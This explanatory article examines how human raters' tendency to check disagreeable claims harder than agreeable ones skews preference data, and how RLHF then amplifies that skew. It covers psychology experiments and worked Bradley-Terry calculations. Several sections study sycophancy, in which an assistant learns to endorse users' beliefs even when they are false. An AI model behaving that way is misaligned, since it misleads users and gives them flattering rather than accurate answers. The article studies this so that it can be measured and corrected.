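# Asymmetric scrutiny by human raters and its effect on preference training data

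## How preference labels are made and where checking matters

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on preference comparisons, in which a person called a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Suppose a rater who favours gun control compares two answers to the question of whether stricter gun laws reduce deaths. Answer A argues that they do, answer B argues that they don't, and each contains one wrong statistic. The rater thinks A's number looks about right and reads on. B's number annoys the rater, who looks it up online and finds the mistake within a minute. The rater then marks A as better.

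Asymmetric scrutiny, which psychologists call disconfirmation bias, is the tendency to check claims you disagree with harder than claims you agree with. Suppose a rater who supports gun control compares an answer for it with an answer against it, checks only the second, and finds an error. The rater prefers the first answer and considers the work careful because, as far as the rater knows, that answer has no errors. An opponent of gun control with the same habits would have preferred the other answer. A model that learns from many such labels can learn that mistakes on one side of a question are penalized less than mistakes on the other.

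### From a prompt to a trained assistant

The process starts with a prompt that a rater writes, a company takes from a user's conversation, or a model generates. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* mentions synthetic prompts among the company's training materials. The assistant, which has usually already learned to imitate good example answers through supervised fine-tuning, then answers the prompt twice. Because a language model picks each next word partly at random, the two answers differ, sometimes in a phrase and sometimes in their conclusion.

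Next, the rater chooses the better of two answers. Developers ask for a choice because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so preference data stands in for one, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. People also tend to find it easier to compare two answers than to score one, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that their comparisons are often more reliable.

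Engineers then fit a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry rule, a statistical model from 1952. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers, the chance that A beats B is the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

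If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1, and the rule gives A a 73% chance of winning. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, since only the difference matters.

Fitting applies the rule in reverse, from choices to scores. Each label pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, and the push is larger when the model gave that result a lower probability. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, a win for A widens the gap with a push of 0.27, and a win for B narrows it with a push of 0.73. The pushes balance, and the gap stays at 1, when A wins about 73 comparisons in 100. (A real reward model is a neural network fitted to many thousands of pairs at once, so what it learns from one prompt also affects its scores on others.) The gap therefore reflects how often raters chose one kind of answer over another, and each choice has the same weight whether or not the rater checked anything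 first. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* makes the broader point that a single number mixes helpfulness, honesty, tone and length with the annotator's psychology and culture, and even with the interface the annotator used.

The last step is to train the assistant itself. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant from drifting too far from where it started. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some developers instead use direct preference optimization, which trains the assistant on the comparisons without a separate reward model but depends just as much on the labels.

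In production, developers keep updating the preference data and the reward models, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), though textbook diagrams show the process as a single pass. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists collecting preference data on answers from the model being trained as one of the main challenges. A company that uses the same pool of raters for each round therefore brings their habits into the data each time.

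### Where the check happens, if it happens

In mathematics and programming, software can often test an answer directly. Elsewhere, *JudgmentBench* (2026) identifies two dominant forms of supervision: preference comparisons, and rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. For a question about gun laws, the rater's judgment may therefore be the only point at which anyone checks the answer against the facts. The reward model learns from the rater's verdict and the assistant learns from the reward model, and neither step includes a fact check.

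How much raters look up depends on the task. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 experts with at least a master's degree compared long research reports on criteria that included usefulness, coherence, completeness and fit to the question. A rater could judge all four without looking up any figures. Raters with many comparisons to get through can't check everything, and an obvious approach is to check whatever looks wrong. Raters with an opinion on the subject are more likely to find the other side's claims suspect, so they would check those claims more often.

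Stored preference data seldom shows whether or how raters checked the answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) lists what these datasets typically contain: the prompt, the candidate answers and the label, often a timestamp, and sometimes a rater identifier. The list does not include a log of what the rater looked up. An auditor who wants to study checking generally has to set up a test for it.

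### Scrutiny, liking, values and carelessness

Asymmetric scrutiny means that a rater checks some answers harder than others, so it affects which errors the rater finds. In an invented example, a rater catches a wrong statistic 60% of the time in a disagreeable answer, one whose conclusion contradicts the rater's belief, and 30% of the time in an agreeable one. If both answers in every pair contain one such error, the rater finds only the disagreeable answer's error in 42% of pairs and only the agreeable answer's in 12%. In the other 46%, the rater finds both or neither and tosses a coin. The agreeable answer then wins 65% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.6 under the Bradley-Terry rule. This gap appears even though the rater has no taste for agreeable answers and decides only by the errors found, or by the coin when those are equal.

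A rater who likes agreeable answers can produce the same 65% without checking anything, by reading both answers and marking A because it feels more comfortable. Something similar may happen with style. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) hypothesizes that people are more likely to believe a confidently worded statement, and that complex language makes its author seem knowledgeable. Both raters score an argument higher because they already accept its conclusion. Psychologists call this the prior belief effect, whatever its cause.

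The two causes have different effects when the answers contain no errors. A rater who merely likes agreement still favours A, while one who checks unevenly has no errors to find in B and should choose each answer about half the time. The difference is less clear in practice, because a determined search can also turn up bad objections to true claims. The two causes also need different remedies. Telling raters to look up every figure in both answers directly addresses uneven checking, but it does less about a rater who finds both errors and still prefers the essay they agree with.

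Raters can also disagree because their values differ. Two raters can look up both statistics, find both mistakes and still choose differently, because one gives more weight to preventing deaths and the other to the freedom to own a gun. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that genuine preferences of this sort belong in the training signal, with methods that can represent more than one view. Correcting such a label would erase an opinion, but the wrong statistic is wrong under either set of values, so uneven checking can be measured even on a contested subject. Some apparent disagreements about values are about the meaning of a word. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. In such cases, the project should rewrite its question.

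A careless rater, such as a tired one who clicks at random, misses errors on both sides alike. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk explain that this kind of noise does limited damage because independent labelling errors centred on the right answer average out as labels accumulate. A persistent shift in one direction remains, however many labels a project buys. They are writing about the effect of stress on raters, and they offer a hypothesis without measurements, but the statistical point holds for any bias that raters share. For example, three raters who all favour gun control and all check only answer B will produce a unanimous label.

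A project should not assume that errors from careless labeling will average out, because they may lean in particular directions. Ghafouri and colleagues found this kind of inconsistency in two datasets of human ratings. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

A consistency check may not catch asymmetric scrutiny. A common way to find careless raters is to show raters the same item again some weeks later and see whether their answers change. The rater from the opening example would probably pass, because their opinion is stable and the statistic they didn't check still looks about right to them, so they give the same label. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own diagnostics, where a rater who consistently takes "helpful" to mean something other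 than its intended meaning looks perfectly reliable on a repeat test.

### The rater's belief and the user's view

An answer can agree with the rater who judges it, the user who wrote the prompt, or both. Research on sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to endorse the user's view even when it is wrong, deals with agreement with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines the user's stance as a position that the message reveals, either outright or through its framing. For example, someone who asks why the experts keep lying about the climate implies a stance without stating it. The paper measures how strongly an answer endorses the user's stance, and this measure does not include the rater's politics.

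In the best-known analysis of real preference labels, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset. They had GPT-4 describe each pair by 23 features, then used the features to predict which answer the human had preferred. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features. This is evidence about agreement with the user, but it doesn't show what the raters themselves believed or what they checked.

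The difference between asymmetric scrutiny and sycophancy matters because they can favour opposite answers. If a user thinks gun laws never work and the rater favours gun control, the rater will disagree with the sycophantic answer and check it more closely, so asymmetric scrutiny works against sycophancy. It works in favour of sycophancy when the rater shares the user's opinion. A rater with no opinion on the topic may also reward agreement with the user, perhaps because they think a polite assistant goes along with people.

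In author-coupled labelling, the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers. If the prompt reveals that person's opinion, an answer that flatters them is also one they are inclined to leave unchecked. The labels alone are not enough to separate the effect of the flattery from the effect of not checking.

### Who still labels in 2026

The large laboratories still use human raters, but public documents give little detail about their role. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the company engages workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) and *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* both list human-preference data in the later training of the Gemini 3 Pro family. The summary also mentions data directly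 from Google's workforce.

Experts do some of this work. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes experienced professionals who helped create data representing real-world knowledge work, but does not specify whether they also compared answers. In the project with 16 experts, at least three people judged each pair and the majority decided. The organisers rotated raters across questions to reduce individual bias, but rotation does not correct for an opinion that most of the 16 hold.

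Users also label answers. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, explains that when a user gives feedback through the thumbs or feedback buttons, the company may use the chat in training. A user who presses a thumb button rates a single answer, with no second one for comparison. That user is normally the person who asked the question, and has no instructions to check anything.

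Models now do part of the judging. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values the company wants the model to have. Anthropic explained that Claude uses the constitution to rank possible responses, and that these rankings can help train later versions. A model judges far faster than a person, but according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, its preferences may carry its own biases into the data. If developers trained the judge on human comparisons, those biases could include ones caused by earlier raters' uneven checking.

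The training summaries from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do not break down preference labels by source, so outsiders cannot tell from them how much of a current assistant's training relies on human comparisons.

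## What experiments show about checking agreeable and disagreeable claims

The participants in experiments on uneven checking were mostly students and online volunteers who read short political arguments, so applying the results to people who rate AI answers is an inference from a similar task. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper gave two invented studies of the death penalty to 48 undergraduates, half of whom supported it and half of whom opposed it. One study appeared to show that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. The students read each study's results, then its methods along with criticisms and replies, and rated how well the researchers had done the work on a scale from −8 to 8.

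Supporters of capital punishment rated the study that found deterrence 1.5 and the study that did not −1.6. Opponents rated them −2.1 and −0.3. Each group therefore rated the study it agreed with higher, by 3.1 points among supporters and 1.8 among opponents. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure with 118 people online and found gaps of 3.2 and 2.8 points.

Lord and colleagues also concluded, from students' own reports of how their minds had changed, that mixed evidence drives the two sides further apart. This conclusion has held up less well. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that genuine polarization happens but is infrequent. When Guess and Coppock randomly varied which evidence people saw, both sides moved in the direction of the evidence. The finding that people rate evidence with bias has held up better. In four studies, Miller, McHoskey and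 colleagues (1993) found substantial bias in how people judged essays on two controversial issues. Those ratings are also what matters for labelling, because a preference label records what a rater thought of an answer, not whether the rater's politics changed afterwards.

The 1979 ratings don't show that students checked one study harder than the other, although Lord and colleagues offered that as the explanation. The researchers gave every student a ready-made list of criticisms, whereas a rater comparing AI answers has to find the flaws alone.

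### Do people work harder on arguments they reject?

Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, tested the explanation directly. They proposed that a reader judges an argument in four steps:

1. Reading the argument automatically brings to mind some of what the reader already believes about the subject.
2. If the argument contradicts those beliefs, the reader deliberately searches memory for material that would undermine it.
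3. The search covers beliefs and arguments that count against the premise or the conclusion.
4. The reader combines whatever the search produced with any other considerations, and judges how strong the argument is.

With an agreeable argument, the reader skips the second and third steps, so fewer objections affect the judgement. If this is right, people should rate disagreeable arguments lower, take longer over them and come up with more objections. Two rival explanations also predict the lower ratings. One is that each side remembers more facts in its own favour. The other, proposed by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, is that people search memory for support for their preferred conclusion whichever argument they are reading. According to Edwards and Smith, both explanations imply that people retrieve about as much material when reading an agreeable argument as when reading a disagreeable one.

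To choose the issues, they surveyed 112 University of Michigan students about 45 statements and picked seven that divided the students roughly evenly. Four to six weeks later, 54 of the students judged 14 arguments, one for each side of each issue. Every argument had one premise and one conclusion. The two premises about the death penalty were that innocent people might be sentenced to death and that a person sentenced to death will never commit another crime. The instructions told students to rate how well the conclusion followed from the premise, and stressed that this differs from whether the conclusion is true. A computer timed their reading.

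On five of the seven issues, students with clear opinions rated the argument they disagreed with about half as strong as the one they agreed with, and spent significantly longer reading it. The five issues were abolishing the death penalty, hitting a child, hiring quotas for minorities, parental consent for abortion, and adoption by gay couples. The arguments were well matched, since the two sides averaged 3.53 and 3.57 on the seven-point scale across all students.

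After the ratings, students saw seven of the conclusions again and had three minutes per conclusion to write down whatever came to mind. Two judges who didn't know the writers' opinions sorted these thoughts into support and refutation. On the same five issues, students who disagreed with a conclusion wrote significantly more refutations than students who agreed with it. The total number of thoughts differed significantly between the two groups on only three issues.

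Opinion had no significant effect on ratings, reading times or refutations for the other two issues, death sentences for murderers under 16 and random checks of drivers' blood alcohol. Edwards and Smith suggest that the students were less familiar with these issues and so less motivated to attack the other side. Their survey supports this only loosely. Students rated their knowledge of both issues at 2.48 out of 4, but they rated their knowledge of gay adoption, which showed the full effect, at 2.50. A labelling project therefore can't assume that its raters check unevenly on every contested topic, or predict the exceptions from how much raters say they know.

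A second experiment, with 85 students at Brown University, used only the argument against the death penalty. Edwards and Smith gave a factual test beforehand and kept only students with middling scores, so that differences in knowledge could not easily explain the result. Students again rated the argument lower when they disagreed with it. Among those who disagreed, students with strong feelings rated it even lower and wrote more refutations than others whose opinions were just as extreme. They also restated the same objection in different words more often. A rater's long written justification could likewise repeat one objection several times.

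In these experiments, "scrutiny" means searching one's own memory. Nobody could look anything up, and the researchers hadn't planted errors in the arguments to see who would find them. Students listed their thoughts after rating, and in response to the conclusion alone. The results are good evidence that people put more effort into objecting to arguments they disagree with, but not that they catch more of the real mistakes in them.

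### Arguments from real campaigns

In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) thought that arguments with one premise and one conclusion were too mild to provoke much bias, so they took arguments from political parties and groups such as the National Rifle Association and edited them to similar length and complexity. In two experiments, with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University, each participant rated four arguments for and four against either gun control or affirmative action. The researchers told participants to set their feelings aside and said they would have to explain the controversy to other students.

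Most participants still rated the agreeable arguments higher. On affirmative action in the first experiment, prior attitudes accounted for 23% of the variation in ratings. Among the third of participants who did best on a political knowledge quiz, the figure was 53%, although that group had only 24 people. The least knowledgeable third showed little or no bias. Taber and Lodge's explanation is that knowledgeable people are better able to counter arguments they dislike.

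On average, participants spent one to two seconds longer reading disagreeable arguments than agreeable ones, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). Knowledgeable participants and those with strong attitudes spent four to seven seconds longer on disagreeable arguments, or 25–50% more time. Participants with little knowledge and weak attitudes spent longer on agreeable arguments. The average difference across a mixed pool of raters could therefore be small even if some raters spend much longer on one kind of argument.

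In the second experiment, participants also wrote down their thoughts about four of the arguments. They wrote more about disagreeable arguments, and nearly all of it was hostile. In some of these comments, participants checked the argument by introducing a new fact or questioning the evidence. In many others, they said only that they disliked the argument or its conclusion, so counting hostile comments would exaggerate how much checking took place.

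Taber and Lodge also tested where people look for information. They showed participants a board of 16 hidden arguments, labelled with the organisations behind them, and let them open eight. Although they told participants to be even-handed, the most knowledgeable chose sources from their own side 70–75% of the time. Raters usually can't choose which answers to read, but they can often choose which websites to check them against. If they choose websites in the same way, they could check two answers unequally even when they look up both.

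### Belief against argument quality

An experiment that uses only equally good arguments can show that people's opinions affect their ratings, but not how much opinion matters compared with quality. Deans-Browne and Singmann (2025) examined both in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*. Participants said how much they believed eight political claims, then rated one argument about each. The good arguments gave relevant evidence, while the bad ones were circular or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition.

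*People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that participants could tell good arguments from bad ones, but their own beliefs affected their ratings more. In the first experiment, the effect of belief was roughly three times that of quality. Asking for opinions first might have prompted participants to use them when rating. In a second experiment, half of the participants gave their opinions only after rating the arguments, and the result was the same.

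A third experiment included arguments that contradicted themselves. For each topic, the left-leaning and right-leaning versions used essentially the same sentences in a different order, followed by opposite conclusions. Both left-leaning and right-leaning participants gave higher ratings to the version that matched their politics. These pairs resemble mirrored items, which are test items with matched quality and form but opposite conclusions. Because the content was nearly identical, the difference in ratings must have come from participants' beliefs about the conclusion.

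The factor of three varies between experiments. *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment with 152 people, in which going from one end of the belief scale to the other changed ratings by 1.95 points on a six-point scale, while replacing an appeal to authority with a good argument changed them by 1.45. *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025) compared good arguments with self-contradictory ones in 112 people and found effects of 1.2 points for belief and 0.68 for quality. The ratio of belief's effect to quality's depends on how bad the bad arguments are, and it compares people at opposite extremes of belief. All of these experiments come from one research team, which concludes more cautiously in *For Everyday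 Arguments* that belief plays "at least as large a role" as quality.

These experiments also indirectly test asymmetric scrutiny. If readers check disagreeable arguments harder, they should notice more of the contradictions in them, so their ratings of good and self-contradictory arguments should differ more when they disagree with the conclusion. But in the experiments by Deans-Browne and colleagues, and in the replication by Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, participants marked disagreeable arguments down by about the same amount whether or not the arguments contradicted themselves. That looks more like a general dislike of disagreeable conclusions than a more careful search for flaws.

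Students who judged one-sentence arguments about spanking and television violence behaved similarly. They were quicker to call an argument unsound when they disagreed with its claim, but their beliefs didn't predict how well they could tell sound arguments from unsound ones. That second result may depend on the statistical method. In Deans-Browne and Singmann's *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning* (2023), an analysis that reduced ratings to "good" or "bad" found that people with stronger beliefs about the arguments were better at telling the good from the bad. The researchers had not expected this, and they thought the methods might differ because of their assumptions.

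### Judgements made in a few seconds

An online experiment with 249 UK residents gives another reason to doubt that bias comes from long searches for objections. Participants judged whether each of 48 arguments about the death penalty, compensation for phishing victims, and climate policy was strong or weak. Half of the arguments met argumentation theorists' standards for a strong argument, and the other half violated them.

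Participants judged an argument's quality correctly 81% of the time when it was a strong argument for their own side or a weak one for the other side, but only 47% of the time when its quality conflicted with their opinion. In the conflicting cases, they recognised 58% of weak arguments on their own side as weak, but only 36% of strong arguments on the other side as strong.

Yet in the conflicting cases, right judgements, where people overcame their opinion, took practically the same time as wrong ones, where they followed it, with medians of 4.9 and 4.8 seconds. The researchers also tracked the computer mouse, because a curved path towards a button suggests hesitation, and found hardly any difference in the paths. Most judgements took little more time than reading the argument, so opinion can distort judgement a lot without any long search. Almost a quarter of responses came within one second,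 which is probably too fast to have read the argument, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

This doesn't contradict the longer reading times that Edwards and Smith found, because the comparison is different. The conflicting cases were weak agreeable arguments and strong disagreeable ones, while the other cases were strong agreeable arguments and weak disagreeable ones. Disagreeable arguments made up half of each group, so any extra time spent on them would increase both groups' reading times equally.

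The experiments suggest that opinion can affect a judgement in at least two ways. Readers with strong views and plenty of knowledge may search for objections to claims they dislike, which takes time. Readers in a hurry may simply favour the conclusion they like. A rater who spends equal time on agreeable and disagreeable answers may therefore still be biased.

### Motive or reasonable doubt?

Researchers agree that belief shifts ratings but disagree about why. Taber and Lodge argue that the cause is motive. A political subject arouses liking or dislike before a person has consciously thought about it, they say, and that feeling then drives the search for objections. This can happen even when people are sincerely trying to be fair.

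The four-step model of Edwards and Smith does not depend on a motive. A footnote leaves open whether a wish to undermine the argument starts the search. They later describe people as motivated to defend their beliefs, but take no position on why. They end by arguing that uneven checking can be rational. Checking takes effort, so it makes sense to check most carefully where a mistake is likely, and an argument for an improbable conclusion is more likely to contain one. Scientists behave this way too. If an experiment fails to show a well-established effect, the researcher looks for a fault in the procedure, but if it shows the effect, the researcher usually moves on. Edwards and Smith cite Jonathan Koehler's 1993 work on how scientists' prior beliefs affect their judgements of evidence. In *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, a review of the wider field, MacCoun (1998)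 also accepts that some biases in judging research break no rule of good reasoning.

People on opposite sides of an issue usually differ in what they know as well as what they want. A supporter of gun control who doubts a claim may be protecting an opinion, or may have read a good deal of evidence against it. Psychologists can separate these explanations by assigning people to sides at random. In an experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) gave over 600 Americans a fake personality test, then randomly assigned them to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. Participants more readily accepted statements that flattered their own team, such as a claim about which country has more Nobel Prize winners. Random assignment rules out a difference in knowledge between the teams,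 so wanting one's own side to do well can shift judgements by itself. However, the experiment measured which statements people accepted, not how hard they checked them.

An older experiment by Ditto and Lopez, which Edwards and Smith describe, came closer to measuring checking. Participants tested their own saliva for an invented enzyme deficiency. Those who believed the result was bad waited about 30 seconds longer before deciding the test was complete, and they suggested more alternative explanations. Even this behavior can be read as Bayesian, since someone who feels healthy has some reason to doubt a bad result.

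Edwards and Smith say the rational defence works only if people formed their beliefs in a sound way, which they doubt is always true of subjects like abortion. The defence also doesn't excuse students who counted rewordings of one objection as separate objections. Taber and Lodge accept that a carefully formed opinion deserves some weight, and say that scepticism becomes bias when it is unreasonably resistant to change.

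The cause of uneven checking matters to a labelling project because it affects which remedy will probably work. A rater who is only saving effort should check both answers if the job requires it and pays for the time. A rater who wants one side to win may still check only superficially. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, suggest a third cause, which is that people may not think of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs.

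### When sensible checking still skews the labels

Take a rater who is 80% sure that stricter gun laws reduce deaths. Answer A argues that they do, answer B argues that they don't, and each relies on one statistic. Suppose an assistant gets the statistic wrong 10% of the time when it argues for a true conclusion, and 40% of the time when it argues for a false one. From the rater's point of view, the chances of an error are:

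$$P(A \text{ wrong}) = 0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.16$$

$$P(B \text{ wrong}) = 0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.34$$

If a check is worth the time only when the chance of an error is above 20%, the rater should check only B, and a rater who is 80% sure of the opposite should check only A. A rater with no opinion gets a 25% chance of an error for each answer and should check both.

Bayes' rule also gives the effect that the check should have on the rater's opinion. If B's statistic turns out to be wrong, confidence that gun laws reduce deaths should rise from 80% to

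$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.34} \approx 0.94$$

If B's statistic turns out to be right, confidence should fall:

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.6}{0.66} \approx 0.73$$

One way to tell reasonable doubt from motivated doubt is to look at what a rater does after finding nothing wrong with B. A reasonable rater becomes a little less sure, while a motivated one keeps looking for another objection.

The effect on the labels can be calculated by assuming that a check always reveals an error, that the rater prefers an answer with no known error, and that the rater chooses at random if both or neither have one. If the rater's 80% confidence is well founded and the rater checks both statistics, A wins 59% of comparisons. This lead is justified because A's statistic is right more often. If the rater checks only B, A wins 67%. Checking only B is a sensible use of the rater's time, but it roughly doubles the gap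 between the two scores that the reward model learns, from about 0.36 to 0.71 under the Bradley-Terry rule.

The result is worse when the confidence is misplaced. Suppose both statistics are wrong 25% of the time, independently of each other. A rater who checks both chooses A in half of the comparisons. A rater who checks only B chooses A 62.5% of the time, which produces a score gap of about 0.5 even though the answers are equally reliable.

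The rational defence of uneven checking is therefore that it makes the best use of one person's time. But the project needs equally good information from its raters about both answers.

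## How a rater's opinion reaches the trained model

A modest bias in checking can become a large change in an assistant's behaviour, as an example with invented numbers shows.

### From missed errors to lost comparisons

Suppose the rater who favours gun control compares many pairs of answers, one agreeable and one disagreeable. As before, the rater catches 30% of errors in agreeable answers and 60% in disagreeable ones. If the rater finds an error in only one answer, they prefer the other; otherwise they pick at random. But each answer now has only a 40% chance of containing an error, so the two sides are equally accurate.

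The rater therefore finds errors in 12% of agreeable answers and 24% of disagreeable ones. In 21.1% of pairs (0.24 × 0.88), the rater finds an error only in the disagreeable answer, so the agreeable one wins. In 9.1% (0.12 × 0.76), the reverse happens. The other 69.8% are decided by the coin flip, so the agreeable answer wins half of them. In total, the agreeable answer wins 56% of comparisons.

The log-odds of winning are the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. They are zero for an even contest, and under the Bradley-Terry rule they equal the difference between two answers' scores. Here they are ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24.

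The calculation simplifies to a short formula. If $e$ is the chance that an answer contains an error, and $c_D$ and $c_A$ are the chances that the rater catches an error in a disagreeable and an agreeable answer, then

$$P(\text{agreeable answer wins}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{e\,(c_D - c_A)}{2}$$

If the answers contain no errors, $e$ is zero and each side wins half the time. Each side also wins half the time if the rater checks nothing or checks both sides equally well. A rater who simply likes agreeable answers would still choose them in all of these cases. Under the formula, this kind of bias also shrinks as assistants become more accurate. With errors in 10% of answers, the agreeable answer wins 51.5% of the time.

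The effect on accuracy is larger than the 56% average suggests. When only one of the two answers contains an error, the correct answer wins 80% of the time if the rater likes its conclusion, but only 65% of the time if the rater dislikes it. The labels favor accuracy in both cases, but less strongly in the second.

### From comparisons to scores

Shapira and colleagues worked out mathematically how such a preference passes into a reward model and then into an assistant. They consider prompts in which the user reveals a false belief, and divide the possible answers into agreeing ones, which endorse the belief, and correcting ones, which don't. The mathematics works for any division of answers into two groups, so it also applies to contested questions. Suppose the user in the gun-control example shares the rater's opinion, so the answer that agrees with the user also agrees with the rater.

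The agreement tilt measures how much raters favour agreeing answers. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, take the probability $P$ that a rater prefers the agreeing one, convert it to log-odds, and average over all such pairs:

$$\text{agreement tilt} = \text{average of } \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

Shapira and colleagues call this the mixed-pair bias statistic. It leaves out comparisons between two agreeing answers or two correcting ones, which don't directly show how much raters value agreement over correction.

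The mean reward gap is the corresponding quantity in the reward model. It is the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of correcting ones, with both averages giving more weight to answers that the assistant is more likely to write before this stage of training. Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap equals the tilt, and so is positive exactly when the tilt is, provided that the Bradley-Terry rule can reproduce the raters' choices and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity.

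Suppose the reward model in the example can't recognise factual errors, so it learns one score for all agreeable answers and another for all disagreeable ones. The gap between the two scores is then 0.24.

The example assumes that both answers are equally likely to contain an error. When the user's belief is false, an answer that endorses it always contains at least one. If the correcting answer still has a 40% chance of an error, and the rater catches 60% of errors on both sides, the agreeing answer wins 32% of the time. If the rater shares the false belief and catches only 30% of errors in agreeing answers, the figure rises to 47%. Uneven checking removes most of the correcting answer's advantage without reversing the preference. The agreeing answer would win more often than it loses only if the rater caught fewer than 24% of its errors.

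### Why training enlarges a small gap

Training balances high scores against a penalty for drifting from the starting behaviour. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{\beta r}$, then rescales the results so they add up to one. Here $r$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ is the optimisation strength, which is larger when the penalty is weaker.

With only two scores, training multiplies the ratio of agreeing to correcting answers by $e^{\beta \times \text{gap}}$. At a strength of $\beta = 5$, a gap of 0.24 gives a factor of about 3.3. An assistant that agreed with the user 50% of the time before training agrees about 77% of the time afterwards.

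At an optimisation strength of 1, the assistant would agree 56% of the time, which is how often the rater preferred agreeable answers. Trained on the same labels at a strength of 10, it would agree 92% of the time. A project that measures a small bias in its raters therefore can't assume the assistant's bias will also be small unless it knows how strongly the developer will optimise.

The starting point matters too. If $p$ is the share of agreeing answers before training, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ among agreeing and correcting answers, then according to Shapira and colleagues

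$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

The change is small when $p$ is close to zero or one. With the same gap and strength as before, agreement rises from 1% to 3%, from 50% to 77%, or from 90% to 97%. Raters' bias therefore has less effect on an assistant with enough factual knowledge that it almost never endorses a false belief.

If correcting answers have the higher scores, $m_1$ is smaller than $m_0$ and training reduces agreement. In either direction, optimisation exaggerates the preference the reward model has learned. Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty on agreement that would cancel the increase in agreement when agreeing answers score higher.

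Developers can also use a reward model without further training, through best-of-N selection. The assistant writes N answers to a prompt, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters. In the example, every agreeing answer scores slightly higher than every disagreeing one, so best-of-4 selection returns an agreeing answer unless all four disagree, which means it returns one 94% of the time. The scores of real answers overlap, so the effect would normally be smaller. In general, selection increases agreement if agreeing answers are overrepresented near the top of the ranking.

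### When the tilt gives the wrong prediction

Raters can prefer agreeing answers in most comparisons and still produce a negative gap. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correcting answer 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons, but the gap, which is their average log-odds of winning, is −0.09 because the fawning answers have very large negative log-odds. Very light training would reduce agreement slightly. Strong training, at a strength of 5, would raise it from 50% to 87%, because the assistant would almost stop writing the fawning answers and favour the other agreeing ones.

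The average gap is a reliable guide only when optimisation is weak. As optimisation gets stronger, a few answers with very high scores matter more. Shapira and colleagues describe a case that can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, and correcting answers score 0 except for one in a hundred, which is excellent and scores 3. The average gap strongly favours agreement. Starting from 50%, agreement rises to 70% at a strength of 1 but falls to 20% at a strength of 3, because the assistant has learned to write the excellent correction. A few high-scoring agreeing answers could likewise outweigh an average gap that favours correction.

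The Bradley-Terry rule may also fit the raters poorly. It gives each answer a single score, so it can't represent preferences that go in a circle. In a counterexample with four answers, two of them agreeing, raters prefer B to D 98% of the time, D to C 94% of the time, and C to B 64% of the time. The tilt is 0.32 in favour of agreement, but the best-fitting scores have a gap of −0.07. Even the gun-control example departs slightly from the rule if the reward model can recognise errors. Scores that fit the rater's other choices imply that a wrong agreeable answer beats a wrong disagreeable one 68% of the time, but the rater chooses it 65% of the time.

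For imperfect fits, Shapira and colleagues prove a lower limit on the gap:

$$\text{gap} \geq \text{tilt} - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

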